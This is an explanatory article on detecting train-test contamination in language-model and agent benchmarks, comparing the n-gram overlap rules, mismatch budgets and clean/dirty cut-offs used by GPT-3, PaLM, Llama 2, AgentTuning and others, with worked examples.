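# Measuring Train-Test Contamination in Agent Benchmarks with Overlap Thresholds and Clean and Dirty Counts

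## What a contamination check compares

*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines train-test contamination as any leakage of evaluation data into training data. A benchmark score should show how well a model handles tasks it has not seen before. If the training data contained those tasks or their answers, a high score may come from memory, and the score alone does not show whether it does.

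Language-model developers have looked for contamination by matching text since at least 2019, when the developers of GPT-2 found that, on average, 3.2% of the eight-word runs in common test sets also occurred in the model's training text. The basic procedure is still much the same. Developers take short runs of text from each test task, search for them in the training data, and count how much of the task turns up. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language models of that name, added a way to sort test tasks into "clean" and "dirty" by the amount of matching text. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied that method to agents. Only someone who has the training data can use the method.

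### Agent benchmarks and trajectories

An agent here is a language model that repeatedly reads the state of an environment and takes an action. A test example is one task instance in a benchmark, and it needs an instruction, an environment to act in, and a checker that scores the outcome.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 instructions from crowd workers, averaging 15.9 words. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers with puffy soles that suit rainy weather, for under 90 dollars. The agent searches and clicks through the store until it buys something. The checker then computes a reward between 0 and 1, which is the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchase satisfies, scaled down if the product is of the wrong type. The sneaker instruction has two attributes (waterproof,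 soft sole), one option (the colour) and one price limit, so a waterproof sneaker with the right colour and price but hard soles gets a reward of 3/4.

Other benchmarks have the same parts in different forms. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the environment is a Linux container and the checker is a suite of test scripts. Each task also comes with a reference solution, as Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*. An agent benchmark thus has several texts that could leak. A leaked reference solution or hidden test helps a model more than a leaked instruction, because it shows how to pass the task and not just what the task is. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a case from a later version of Terminal-Bench, in which one task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale without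 specifying vocal ranges. When asked to list the task's instructions, the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden tests enforce.

Developers improve a model's work as an agent by fine-tuning it (training it further) on trajectories, each a record of an agent's steps on one task. Zeng and colleagues write a trajectory as a conversation (u₁, a₁, …, uₙ, aₙ), where each u is what the user or environment supplies and each a is the model's reply, with a final reward r between 0 and 1. Training makes the model more likely to produce each a, given everything before it. This makes a leak more serious, because a successful trajectory contains both the instruction and a worked solution. If a test instruction appeared in one, the model would also be trained on its answer.

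### AgentTuning and its six tasks

AgentTuning is a useful example because its developers published the training trajectories, the test results and a contamination check. Zeng and colleagues started with 35,341 instructions and had GPT-4 attempt them, with GPT-3.5 doing part of the web-browsing work. They kept the 1,866 trajectories that earned a full reward of 1, or at least 2/3 on one especially hard task, and called this dataset AgentInstruct. They fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on a mixture of one part agent data to four parts general conversation, and named the resulting models AgentLM.

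The trajectories cover six held-in tasks, meaning that the developers train and test on the same task types but use different instances. The test instances come from the AgentBench suite (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023).

| Held-in task | What the agent does | Source of training instructions | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Carries out household chores in a text game, such as putting a pan on the dining table | Training split | 336 |
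| WebShop | Buys a product that fits a shopper's request | Training split | 351 |
| Mind2Web | Picks the next click, selection or typed entry on a web page | Training split | 122 |
| Knowledge Graph | Answers multi-step questions by querying Freebase, a store of some 3 billion facts | Training split | 324 |
| Database | Answers questions about tables, or changes them, with SQL commands | An existing SQL benchmark (360) and GPT-4 (178) | 538 |
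| Operating System | Answers questions or performs jobs in a Linux shell | GPT-4 | 195 |

Fine-tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 6% to 86%, above GPT-4's 78%, and its WebShop reward from 1.5 to 64.9 out of 100. Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the removal of elementary errors, because the original Llama 2 models often repeated themselves or issued invalid actions. That is plausible for models that started near zero. Gains were smaller on six held-out tasks, whose types do not appear in the trajectories, but either practice on a task type or leaked test examples would produce such a gap.

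### How test tasks enter training data

The most familiar route to contamination is web text, because crawlers gathering pretraining data collect benchmark files from public repositories. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, which preserve a problem's structure even where the benchmark file is missing. It also includes deliberate contamination by developers who want a better leaderboard position.

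Test sets do end up in pretrained models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, wrote out other test questions that were not in its input. Over all runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, along with the reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. AgentTuning's check cannot detect this kind of contamination because it searches the fine-tuning data, not the far larger body of text on which Meta pretrained Llama 2.

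Training tasks can also share a source with the test. For four of the six held-in tasks, Zeng and colleagues took instructions from the training split of a dataset whose other instances serve as the test. Separate splits should keep the instances apart, though the training and test instances will still have similar wording. Database had no training split, so they derived training tasks from BIRD, a benchmark of questions with matching SQL queries. If the test tasks also came from BIRD, the same questions could appear in both training and test. This is less likely because BIRD is not among the five sources Liu and colleagues list for their Database tasks, which include WikiSQL and WikiTableQuestions.

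A shared source can matter even when no test item leaks. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) give the example in *Benchmark Contamination* of a private genomics benchmark built from published case reports. Nobody outside has seen the questions, but the reports are in ordinary web crawls. They distinguish this from a direct leak by asking whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure.

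A model can also write the training tasks. Zeng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to invent Operating System tasks, each with a reference solution and an evaluation script, and to invent the Database tasks that insert, update or delete rows. A model that has seen a benchmark may reproduce its items, and near-copies are even more likely when a developer gives it benchmark examples as a pattern for new tasks. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports widespread similarity between synthetic training sets and public coding tests but does not settle the cause. The number of short, self-contained, interview-style problems is limited, so a large synthetic set might cover most of them without any copying. Pi and colleagues also had a model write training tasks from seed problems. To guard against copies, they deleted every training prompt that shared a run of 14 tokens with a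 Terminal-Bench test sample.

Zeng and colleagues say they ran a check because GPT-4 might write an instruction identical to one in the test set, or the test tasks might come from the same dataset as their own. The first concern is better founded than their wording suggests, because GPT-4 wrote tasks for both the training and test sets. About half of AgentBench's 144 Operating System test examples came from humans, and GPT-4 generated most of the rest.

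An agent with web access can also find answers in search results during the test. Searching the training data cannot detect this problem, which *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats separately.

### Counting overlap in one sentence

A language model reads text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. For a small example, let every word be one token, ignore punctuation and capitals, and set n to 3. Suppose the test example is this instruction:

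*Find the small red mug in the kitchen, wash it in the sink and put it on the top shelf.*

The test example has 20 tokens and so 18 overlapping 3-grams, beginning with "find the small" and "the small red". A token is contaminated if it lies inside a run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. The example rate is the fraction of the example's tokens that are contaminated, and each token counts once however many matching runs cover it. The table gives the result for three possible training texts, each taken alone.

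| Training text | Longest shared run | Contaminated tokens | Example rate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She left her keys in the kitchen. | in the kitchen | 3 of 20 | 15% | Clean |
| Wash it in the sink and put it on the table. | wash it … on the | 10 of 20 | 50% | Middle band |
| Find the small red mug in the kitchen, wash it in the sink and put it on the table. | find the … on the | 18 of 20 | 90% | Dirty |

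The labels follow the cut-offs in *Llama 2*. An example is clean if its rate is under 20%, dirty if its rate is about 80% or more, and in the middle band otherwise. Real checks use runs longer than three tokens, because short phrases such as "in the kitchen" occur in many unrelated texts. With runs of ten, the length Zeng and colleagues chose, the first row would drop to zero and the other two would not change.

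### Overlap, leak and inflated score

The last row of the table is dirty, but the training text puts the mug on the table and the test text puts it on the top shelf. An agent that replayed the training solution would fail the test. Two texts can share many strings and still pose different tasks. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) makes a related criticism of the Llama 2 method, arguing that tokens mean different things in different contexts, so counting repeated ones can misclassify uncontaminated text as contaminated.

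A leaked test example is one that appeared in the training data, whole or nearly whole. To confirm a leak, someone has to compare the test example with the matching training text and judge whether they are the same item. For text that a model generates, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* requires the complete question, its options or context, and the reference answer to all match, ignoring only capitalization and spacing. The amount leaked also matters, and Ravaut and colleagues distinguish cases where only the input got into the training data from cases where both the input and its label, the correct answer, did.

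Even a confirmed leak does not show whether a score was inflated, which has to be judged from the model's performance. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, ask whether a model gains any unfair advantage from an example that occurs once in a training corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. They calculate an estimated performance gain by subtracting the score on the clean part of the benchmark from the score on the full benchmark. A model that scores 60% overall and 55% on the clean examples has an estimated gain of 5 points.

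A harsher calculation marks every leaked example wrong, which lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66. The remaining 3.66 points come from problems with no detected leak, but the model could presumably have solved some of the leaked problems unaided. Scores can also rise with little or no matching text, for instance after training on paraphrased test questions, so a low overlap count is weak evidence that a score is sound.

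### The check, in order

1. Choose which text to compare on each side, for example the instructions of the test examples and the full trajectories in the training data.
2. Split both into tokens.
3. Search the training data for every run of n tokens in each test example. A mismatch budget sets how many tokens may differ inside a run that still counts as a match. Zeng and colleagues used runs of 10 and a budget of 4.
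4. Mark each token inside a matching run as contaminated.
5. Compute the example rate for each test example.
6. Label each example clean or dirty by the cut-offs, or leave it in the middle band.
7. Report, for each task, a single contamination percentage (the task rate) and the numbers of clean and dirty examples.
8. Read the dirty examples next to the training text they match, and decide whether any of them leaked.
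9. Compare the model's score on the full benchmark with its score on the clean part.

The contamination appendix to *AgentTuning* ends at step 8 and reports a task rate of 47.18% for WebShop, with one dirty example out of 200.

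## Choosing the text to compare and the rule for a match

The WebShop rate depends on both what the data contained and how Zeng and colleagues searched it. A developer running such a check has to choose which parts of a test example to look for, how to clean the text, whether to count in words or tokens, how long a shared run must be and how many differences to ignore, and any of these choices can move an example from clean to dirty.

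### Which text to compare

The instruction is a good text to compare first because every test example has one and its wording doesn't change between runs. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search engine for very large text collections, compares only the test questions, not the answers. A question is usually long enough to identify the example, while an answer may be a single number or a multiple-choice option. OpenAI also left out the answers for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). This may produce more false positives, as OpenAI acknowledged, because a question can occur in training data without its answer.

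Searching for the answer may also be worthwhile. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on data that included test material from SQuAD, a reading test. Adding only the test inputs raised the average score from 9.07 to 9.78, and also adding the prompts and answers raised it to 11.45. In an agent benchmark, the reference solution is the answer, but a solution of one short shell command will appear in training data by coincidence. For multiple-choice tests, Singh and colleagues join the correct option to the question, so that a short answer counts only as part of a longer run of text. That works less well for trajectories, where reasoning and observations separate the instruction from the command that solves the task.

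Observations, the text that the environment shows the agent, cause more trouble. Reading tests have a similar problem with background passages. *Llama 2* gives the example of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Its passages come word for word from the web, but its questions and answers do not. GPT-3's developers marked over 90% of the examples in DROP, another reading test, as dirty, then found that the matching documents contained only the passages. In a held-in agent task, training and test episodes run in the same kind of environment, so they share room descriptions or product pages even when the tasks differ. Zeng and colleagues found that ALFWorld's task descriptions often match observations in their training data, because both name many household objects. Searching only the training instructions would avoid these matches, but it would miss a test instruction that appeared elsewhere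 in a trajectory. It is safer to search everything and record which field each match came from.

Comparing whole prompts is riskier because an agent's prompt contains a lot of fixed wording. Llama 2 searches for "fully verbalized" test samples, meaning the complete text that the model receives during the test. AgentTuning's ALFWorld prompt opens with more than 150 words of rules, and the task that follows may be eight words long. If the training trajectories open with the same rules, a comparison of full prompts would label every ALFWorld test example dirty. AgentTuning does not specify which part of each example was compared, but it labels 34 of the 50 ALFWorld examples clean, so the comparison probably left the rules out.

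It is sensible to search whole trajectories in the training data, but a trajectory makes a poor test text because it exists only after an agent has attempted the task, and it changes with the agent. The instruction, the opening observation and the reference solution are the parts of a test example that a developer can fix in advance.

### Case, punctuation and the unit of text

Normalising text means removing differences in formatting before searching for matches. For GPT-3, OpenAI put everything in lower case and ignored punctuation. For GPT-4, it deleted all spaces and symbols, leaving only letters and digits. Either method catches reformatted copies, and seldom makes two different passages of ordinary prose match.

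Case and punctuation carry meaning in commands and code. The Linux command `grep -v` prints the lines that do not match a pattern, and `grep -V` prints the program's version number, but the two are identical after conversion to lower case. Singh and colleagues also found a case in which normalising may have hurt detection in plain text. For the Pythia models on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the two methods that left the text unchanged were better at identifying examples that had raised the score than the two that normalised it. This result covers only one benchmark and one family of models, so it justifies trying both ways rather than abandoning normalisation.

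The next choice is whether to compare words or tokens. Words are easy to read and do not depend on any particular model. Models train on tokens, which also suit code and numbers because those have no clear word boundaries. But two models with different tokenizers can get different contamination rates for the same benchmark and training data.

The same n also covers less text in tokens than in words. Llama 2's tokenizer splits every number into single digits, so "60.00" becomes at least five tokens. The phrase "and price lower than 60.00 dollars", which ends one of the WebShop instructions that Zeng and colleagues quote, has six words but at least ten tokens. This phrase alone could produce a match under a rule that requires ten shared tokens, but not under one that requires ten shared words, assuming that Zeng and colleagues used the tokenizer of the models they were training.

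### Run length

Longer runs produce fewer coincidental matches but miss short examples. An example of T tokens contains T − n + 1 runs of length n, or none if T is smaller than n. An example with no runs cannot match, so the check labels it clean even if it leaked. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* notes this problem for SST-2, a sentiment test in which many sentences have fewer than eight words.

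"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020), the GPT-3 paper, chose n, the number of consecutive words that must match, separately for each benchmark. It set n to the 5th percentile of example length in words, so about 95% of the examples were long enough to contain a run of n words. It capped n at 13 to save computation and kept it at 8 or above, except on artificial word puzzles, because shorter runs gave too many accidental matches. A single shared run made an example dirty. This rule can mark examples as dirty when they merely quote something well known, but it suited the purpose of finding a clean subset that others could trust.

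For PaLM (2022), Google's developers counted an example as contaminated only if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data, which made the rule less sensitive to a single quotation.

For GPT-4, OpenAI compared characters instead of words. Its check picks three random 50-character strings from each test example, or uses the whole example if it is shorter than that, and counts the example as contaminated if any of them occurs in the training data. Sampling reduces the amount of searching but makes the result partly random. If the training data contains half of an example's possible 50-character strings, three independent picks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If it contains a tenth of them, the probability falls to about 27%. *Infini-gram mini* avoids this randomness by taking a 50-character string starting at every word.

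Developers who match text to delete training data, rather than to label test examples, can use a less precise rule, because a false match only removes some training text. The developers of Qwen-2.5-Coder removed every training item that shared a 10-gram with a test set, according to Ravaut and colleagues. The 14-token filter that Pi and colleagues applied to their terminal tasks in 2026 works the same way. Neither length has much theoretical justification. Singh and colleagues compared n-gram methods and found that values of n above 8 missed contamination that affected scores, which favours shorter runs.

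### Llama 2's mismatch budget and AgentTuning's

An exact match fails if one token differs, and a copied test question may easily have a changed name or an extra bracket. Llama 2's developers therefore allowed a few differences, but only after a long exact match. Their rule works as follows:

1. Find a run of ten tokens that is identical in the test example and the training data.
2. Extend it for as long as the two texts continue to agree, passing over up to four positions where they differ.
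3. End the run on a token that agrees, so that no mismatch trails at the end.

The appendix to *Llama 2* is slightly inconsistent about the minimum run length. It defines a contaminated token as one in a shared run "longer than 10 tokens", but also refers to "10(+)-skipgrams" and tests minimum lengths starting at 10. The intended minimum is probably ten. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, likewise counts tokens in shared "10-grams (or longer)". The difference can matter for short texts. In the kitchen example above, the training text about washing and the sink shares a run of exactly ten tokens with the test instruction, so its example rate would fall from 50% to zero if the rule required eleven.

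Zeng and colleagues say they follow Llama 2, but they describe a different rule. They match 10-grams "while allowing for at most 4 tokens of mismatch", and they do not require any part of the run to be exact. As worded, six shared tokens in ten would suffice. Take these two instructions and treat each word as a token:

- *Put a clean mug on the shelf in the kitchen*
- *Put a hot plate on the table in the hallway*

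The object, its condition, the piece of furniture and the room all differ. The six shared words are "put", "a", "on", "in" and two uses of "the". Under AgentTuning's wording, the pair is a match and all ten tokens of the test instruction are contaminated. Under Llama 2's rule, nothing matches because the pair never shares more than two words in a row.

Llama 2's rule is stricter than AgentTuning's even when a match uses all four mismatches it allows. The shortest such match has ten exact tokens, four mismatches and one more token that agrees, so 11 of its 15 tokens (73%) are shared. AgentTuning's minimum is 60%, and the shared tokens can be scattered anywhere.

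One example suggests that Zeng and colleagues used a looser rule than Llama 2's, though they may have run Llama 2's rule and summarised it loosely. They report that a WebShop request for a queen-size bedspread set matches "i want a queen size upholstered platform bed". The longest run of words the two share is "a queen size", which is too short to contain ten identical tokens. Llama 2's rule would therefore not match them unless the training instruction continues past the part they quote. Only the matching code they ran would show which rule they used.

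The looser rule makes AgentTuning's check more sensitive, and so more likely to produce a high rate when nothing leaked. This is acceptable in a search for leaks if someone then reads the matches. But AgentTuning's percentages are not comparable with Llama 2's, even though both checks use 10 and 4. It is also unclear whether a mismatch budget helps at all. Singh and colleagues tried budgets from zero to five, and the settings they judged best allowed no mismatches.

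### One pair of instructions under five rules

In ALFWorld, the test instruction "cool some mug and put it in coffeemachine" differs by one word from a training instruction, "heat some mug and put it in coffeemachine". Zeng and colleagues label the test example dirty.

Each instruction has eight words, so a 10-gram rule based on tokens can work only if the tokenizer splits some of them. Llama 2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces and usually keeps common words whole but splits unusual ones, such as "coffeemachine". The example was dirty, so if Zeng and colleagues compared the instruction alone, its eight words came to at least ten tokens. The table assumes this, and also that "cool" and "heat" are one token each.

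| Check | What the texts must share | Result for the mug pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | One run of n words, here the minimum of 8 | No match, because only seven words in a row agree |
| PaLM | At least 70% of the 8-grams | No match, because the only run of eight words differs in its first word |
| GPT-4 | Any of three 50-character strings, or the whole text if it is shorter | No match, because the whole text has 34 letters and begins differently |
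| Llama 2 | Ten exact tokens, then up to four mismatches | 0% if the instruction has 10 tokens; 91% if it has 11 |
| AgentTuning, as worded | Ten tokens, of which up to four may differ | 100%, whether it has 10 tokens or more |

The Llama 2 row changes sharply because the mismatch comes at the start of the instruction. Llama 2's rule allows no mismatch in the first ten tokens of a run, so the run has to begin at "some". If the instruction has ten tokens, nine are left and the example is clean. If it has eleven, ten are left and the example rate is 10/11. On the stricter reading of "longer than 10 tokens", the change would come at twelve. The same example could therefore be clean or dirty depending on how the tokenizer splits "mug" or "coffeemachine".

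Each of these results is partly right. An agent that heated the mug would fail the test, which supports the three rules that find no match. But an agent trained on the heating task would have practised finding the mug and putting it in the coffee machine, which is most of the test task. A mismatch budget treats every token alike, even though the one word that differs between these instructions changes the task.

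### How much the settings change the result

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* measures the effect of the settings on a larger scale. It applies various rules for detecting overlap with a benchmark to a training corpus of 1.95 million documents and counts how many documents each rule would flag. The results are shares of training documents, not of test examples, and one flagged sentence is enough to flag a document.

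For SQuAD, a version of Llama 2's rule with n lowered to 6 flagged 76.38% of the documents when the cut-off was 70% of tokens, and 43.08% when it was 80%. A version of PaLM's rule with runs of five and a cut-off of 70% flagged 0.0077%. At the 70% cut-off, the two rules therefore flagged roughly 1.5 million and 150 documents respectively. It is hard to believe that most of a general text corpus contains leaked copies of SQuAD questions, since the set used has only 10,600 of them.

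Small changes in n also affect the result, even without a percentage cut-off. For a benchmark of news summaries, the share of documents with at least one matching run fell from 3.48% at nine words to 1.32% at ten and 0.54% at eleven. The SQuAD figures overstate the uncertainty in a normal check, because a run of six tokens is well below the length Llama 2's developers used. The news figures are more representative, because they use lengths close to those that developers commonly choose. A contamination percentage means almost nothing unless it is published with its n, unit and cut-off.

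### Removing standard wording before the search

Some matches come from standard phrases that appear in thousands of documents, and requiring a longer matching run is a clumsy way to exclude them. When GPT-3's developers filtered their training data, they instead ignored any 13-gram that occurred in more than ten training documents, because they had found that most of these were legal boilerplate, common sayings or similar text.

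Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, go further. Their dataset of 211 billion tokens includes instructions written for agents, although their check covers question-answering, coding and similar benchmarks. They first build an index of the test text:

1. Convert the text to lower case, standardise its characters, split it into tokens and delete common words such as "the" and "in".
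2. Form every run of 13 from what remains.
3. Delete runs that fit a list of patterns for exam instructions, formatting marks and other boilerplate.
4. Delete every run that also occurs in the benchmark's own training split.

They then prepare each training document the same way and flag it if it contains at least three different runs from the index and these make up at least 0.1% of the document's distinct runs. Three matches are enough in a document with up to 3,000 distinct runs, but a document with 20,000 needs 20 matches. The percentage keeps very long documents from being flagged for a few accidental matches.

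The check flagged 0.14% of about 346 million documents. Almost all of them matched one of two sets of programming problems. HumanEval alone accounted for 341,554 documents, compared with five for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the code matches to their large collection of public programs, which contains common snippets. Their filters evidently work better on prose than on code, so they may also work poorly on shell or database tasks.

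The method can also miss short instructions. Deleting common words from the 20-word kitchen instruction leaves about ten words, too few to form a 13-word run. WebShop instructions are even shorter on average, so many of them could appear in full in the training data without producing a match. An agent developer who used this method would need a much smaller n.

Deleting runs shared with the training split is the most useful idea for held-in tasks, and it needs the most care. ALFWorld's training and test instructions follow the same patterns. If the runs are short enough, this step would remove "some mug and put it in coffeemachine" from the index, because the training split contains it, and keep the run that begins with "cool". The check would then flag a copy of the test instruction but not the similar instruction about heating.

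However, Zeng and colleagues took their ALFWorld training instructions from that same training split, so deleting its runs from the index would remove every exact match between the test instructions and those training instructions. If the benchmark's creators had accidentally put the same task in both splits, the check would report no overlap for it. A developer who uses this step should therefore compare the two splits directly and remove any duplicates before building the index.

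## Scoring each example and setting the clean and dirty cut-offs

The search gives each test example a list of runs of text that also occur in the training data. The developer turns that list into a score, then decides which scores count as clean and which as dirty. The same matches can make an example clean under one formula and dirty under another, so a label is hard to interpret without knowing the formula used.

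### Four scores for the same matches

A test example of T tokens contains T − n + 1 runs of length n. The simplest score records whether any run matches. Developers can also calculate the share of runs that match, the share of tokens inside any matching run (the example rate), or the share of tokens in the longest match.

Here is an invented shopping instruction with 40 words, each counted as one token:

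*I am looking for a pair of waterproof brown hiking boots for men in size eleven, and the price should be lower than ninety dollars. Before buying, check that the boots can be returned free of charge within thirty days.*

Suppose the training data contains no copy of this instruction, but two other texts overlap with it. One is a different request, "Find blue running shoes for men in size eleven, and the price should be lower than ninety dollars", which shares a stretch of 14 tokens with the instruction. The other is a store policy, "All our boots can be returned free of charge within thirty days", which shares a stretch of 10. With n = 10, the instruction has 31 10-token runs. The 14-token stretch contains five of them and the 10-token stretch contains one.

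If the training data instead contains the whole instruction with "should" changed to "must", the exact matching stretches are 19 and 20 tokens long and contain 10 and 11 runs, respectively.

| Score | Formula | Two unrelated texts | Copy with one word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any match | 1 if any run matches, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of n-grams | Matching runs ÷ (T − n + 1) | 6/31 = 19% | 21/31 = 68% |
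| Share of tokens | Tokens inside any matching run ÷ T | 24/40 = 60% | 39/40 = 98% |
| Longest match | Tokens in the longest match ÷ T | 14/40 = 35% | 20/40 = 50% |

The any-match score is the same in both cases. The share of tokens is fairly high for the unrelated texts, at 60%, because it adds up pieces from different documents. Singh and colleagues introduced the longest-match score to avoid this, and found it was the best overall guide to which examples had raised a model's score. But one changed word near the middle of a copied instruction cuts the longest-match score in half, unless the search has a mismatch budget.

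The share of n-grams separates these two cases most widely, but small differences can change it a lot. Changing "should" breaks ten runs at once. One more matching token can double the score, because eight matching tokens in a row contain one 8-gram and nine contain two. With exact matches, the share of n-grams is never higher than the share of tokens and can be much lower. A cut-off of 20% or 80% therefore sets a different standard for each score.

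### The cut-offs in use

The any-match rule in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) is the same as a cut-off just above zero on any of the other scores. According to Ravaut and colleagues, PaLM's developers chose ten datasets that seemed at risk because of how they were built, and split each into clean and contaminated parts at a cut-off of 70% of 8-grams matching. Under that rule, the changed-word copy above would count as contaminated, because 25 of its 33 8-grams match (76%). With 10-grams, it would fall just short of 70%.

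| Check | Score | Clean | Middle band | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Any match | No match | None | Any match |
| PaLM | Share of 8-grams | Under 70% | None | 70% or more |
| Llama 2 | Share of tokens | Under 20% | 20% to 80% | Over 80% |
| Infini-gram mini | Share of 50-character strings | Under 20% | 20% to just under 80% | 80% or more |

For *Llama 2*, Meta wanted two groups with high precision, meaning that few examples in either group are mislabeled. The any-match rule makes only the clean group precise, because its dirty group includes everything from an example that quotes one common phrase to a complete copy. A single cut-off at 70% is also awkward because it puts examples that score 69% and 71% in opposite groups. Using two cut-offs keeps doubtful cases out of both groups.

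Precision matters because developers compare a model's scores on the two groups. Suppose a model solves 90% of leaked examples and 50% of the rest. If every dirty example leaked, the model scores 40 points higher on the dirty group than on the clean group. If half the dirty examples are false alarms, it scores 70% on the dirty group and the gap shrinks to 20 points.

The 20% and 80% cut-offs are arbitrary, and *Llama 2* does not derive them. Llama 3's developers chose a cut-off by its effect on scores. When Singh and colleagues did the same for each model and benchmark, their best cut-offs were between 4% and 40%. An example with overlap far below 80% may therefore still have helped a model, which is a good reason not to ignore the middle band.

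The word "clean" can also describe a whole dataset. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes an audit for AI agents that select training data. The audit flags exact copies of test items and near-copies with an 8-gram similarity of at least 0.8. It then gives the selection a label for each benchmark. The label is HIGH_RISK if the rate of exact copies reaches 10% or the rate of near-copies reaches 20%, and WARNING if they reach only 5% or 10%, respectively. Anything lower is CLEAN, so a selection with a 4% rate of exact copies can still be CLEAN. Only HIGH_RISK stops the agent from submitting its data.

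### What the middle band can hide

*Infini-gram mini* uses Llama 2's cut-offs but calls the middle band "suspicious". It scores each example by the share of its 50-character strings that occur in the training data. Because this is a share of n-grams, 80% is harder to reach than it is with Llama 2's score. The researchers searched several collections of web text for examples from 24 benchmarks, testing at most 1,000 from each. The collections included DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte training set from the DataComp-LM project, and a general web crawl from January 2025.

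| Benchmark | Web text | Examples | Suspicious | Dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | January 2025 crawl | 880 | 188 | 0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | DCLM-baseline | 1,000 | 341 | 0 |
| BigBenchHard (mixed reasoning) | January 2025 crawl | 1,000 | 357 | 14 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | DCLM-baseline | 1,000 | 4 | 341 |

Some of the paper's dirty counts differ from its percentages. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it gives 76 dirty examples out of 1,000 in one place and 5.5% in another. These differences are too small to affect the contrast between HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. HellaSwag looks uncontaminated if only dirty examples are counted, but a third of its examples overlap substantially with DCLM-baseline. ARC-Challenge has almost no examples between the clean and dirty cut-offs, which suggests that web pages either copy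 its questions whole or do not contain them.

The suspicious examples could be partial leaks, source passages or standard wording. The counts don't distinguish between these, so someone would have to read a sample to find out. Programming problems often describe their input and output in similar terms, which may account for much of the LiveCodeBench figure. If the developer doesn't report the suspicious examples separately, readers will not know there is anything to check. *DataComp-LM* gives the share of dirty examples and the share that are "not clean" for each benchmark, and subtracting the first from the second gives the suspicious share.

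The dirty group in *Infini-gram mini* is fairly precise. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each dirty example with a snippet of matching web text, and it classified only 1% to 3.1% as false positives, depending on the collection. In the January 2025 crawl, 58% of the dirty examples appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and another 6.2% appeared with the answer in other words. A further 30.2% appeared without the answer.

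A dirty label usually meant that the question had leaked, but it was weaker evidence that the answer had. Most of the dirty GSM8K examples came from a dataset that reuses the questions with deliberate errors in the solutions and final answers, to test whether models can spot mistakes. Training on that data could lower a model's GSM8K score.

Dirty rates also depend on when the web text was collected. AIME-2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had no dirty examples when checked against DCLM-baseline, whose text goes up to 2022, but had three when checked against the January 2025 crawl. A benchmark that is clean against an older training set may therefore not be clean against a newer one.

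These findings support the 80% cut-off for exact matches between question sets and web text. The support is weaker for agent tasks, because their instructions are often shorter and built from templates, and a check like AgentTuning's may also allow mismatches.

### How length changes the label

If the search allows only exact matches, the smallest possible match covers n tokens and gives an example of T tokens a rate of n/T. This one match makes the example dirty if n/T is at least 0.8, so T is at most 1.25n. It leaves the example clean only if n/T is below 0.2, so T is greater than 5n.

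| Run length n | Too short to match | One match makes it dirty | One match puts it in the middle band | One match leaves it clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Under 8 tokens | 8 to 10 | 11 to 40 | Over 40 |
| 10 | Under 10 tokens | 10 to 12 | 13 to 50 | Over 50 |
| 13 | Under 13 tokens | 13 to 16 | 17 to 65 | Over 65 |

With n = 10, a match of ten tokens gives a 12-token instruction a rate of 83% and a 13-token instruction a rate of 77%. One extra word in the instruction moves it from dirty to the middle band, although the overlap is the same. (With n = 8, one match in a ten-token example gives exactly 80%, which is dirty for *Infini-gram mini* but not under Llama 2's "over 80%".)

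For examples of up to 5n tokens, the 20% cut-off is equivalent to an any-match rule. With n = 10, an example of 50 tokens or fewer is clean only if nothing matches. A 20-token instruction scores either zero or at least 50%. At one token per word, a 10-token match gives a typical 16-word WebShop instruction a rate of 62.5%, and a 13-token match makes it dirty.

Allowing some mismatched tokens makes it even easier for an example to count as dirty. Under AgentTuning's rule as worded, a 12-token instruction could be dirty when only six of its tokens match the training text.

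PaLM's score is much stricter with short examples. If only one n-gram matches, an example of T words scores 1/(T − n + 1), which reaches 70% only if the example is exactly n words long. A 12-word instruction has five 8-grams, and at least four must match to reach 70%, so at least 11 of its 12 words must match.

Long examples have the opposite problem. Suppose a developer scores a 30-token instruction together with a 200-token room description. If the whole instruction leaked but the description did not, the example rate is 30/230, or 13%, and the example is labeled clean.

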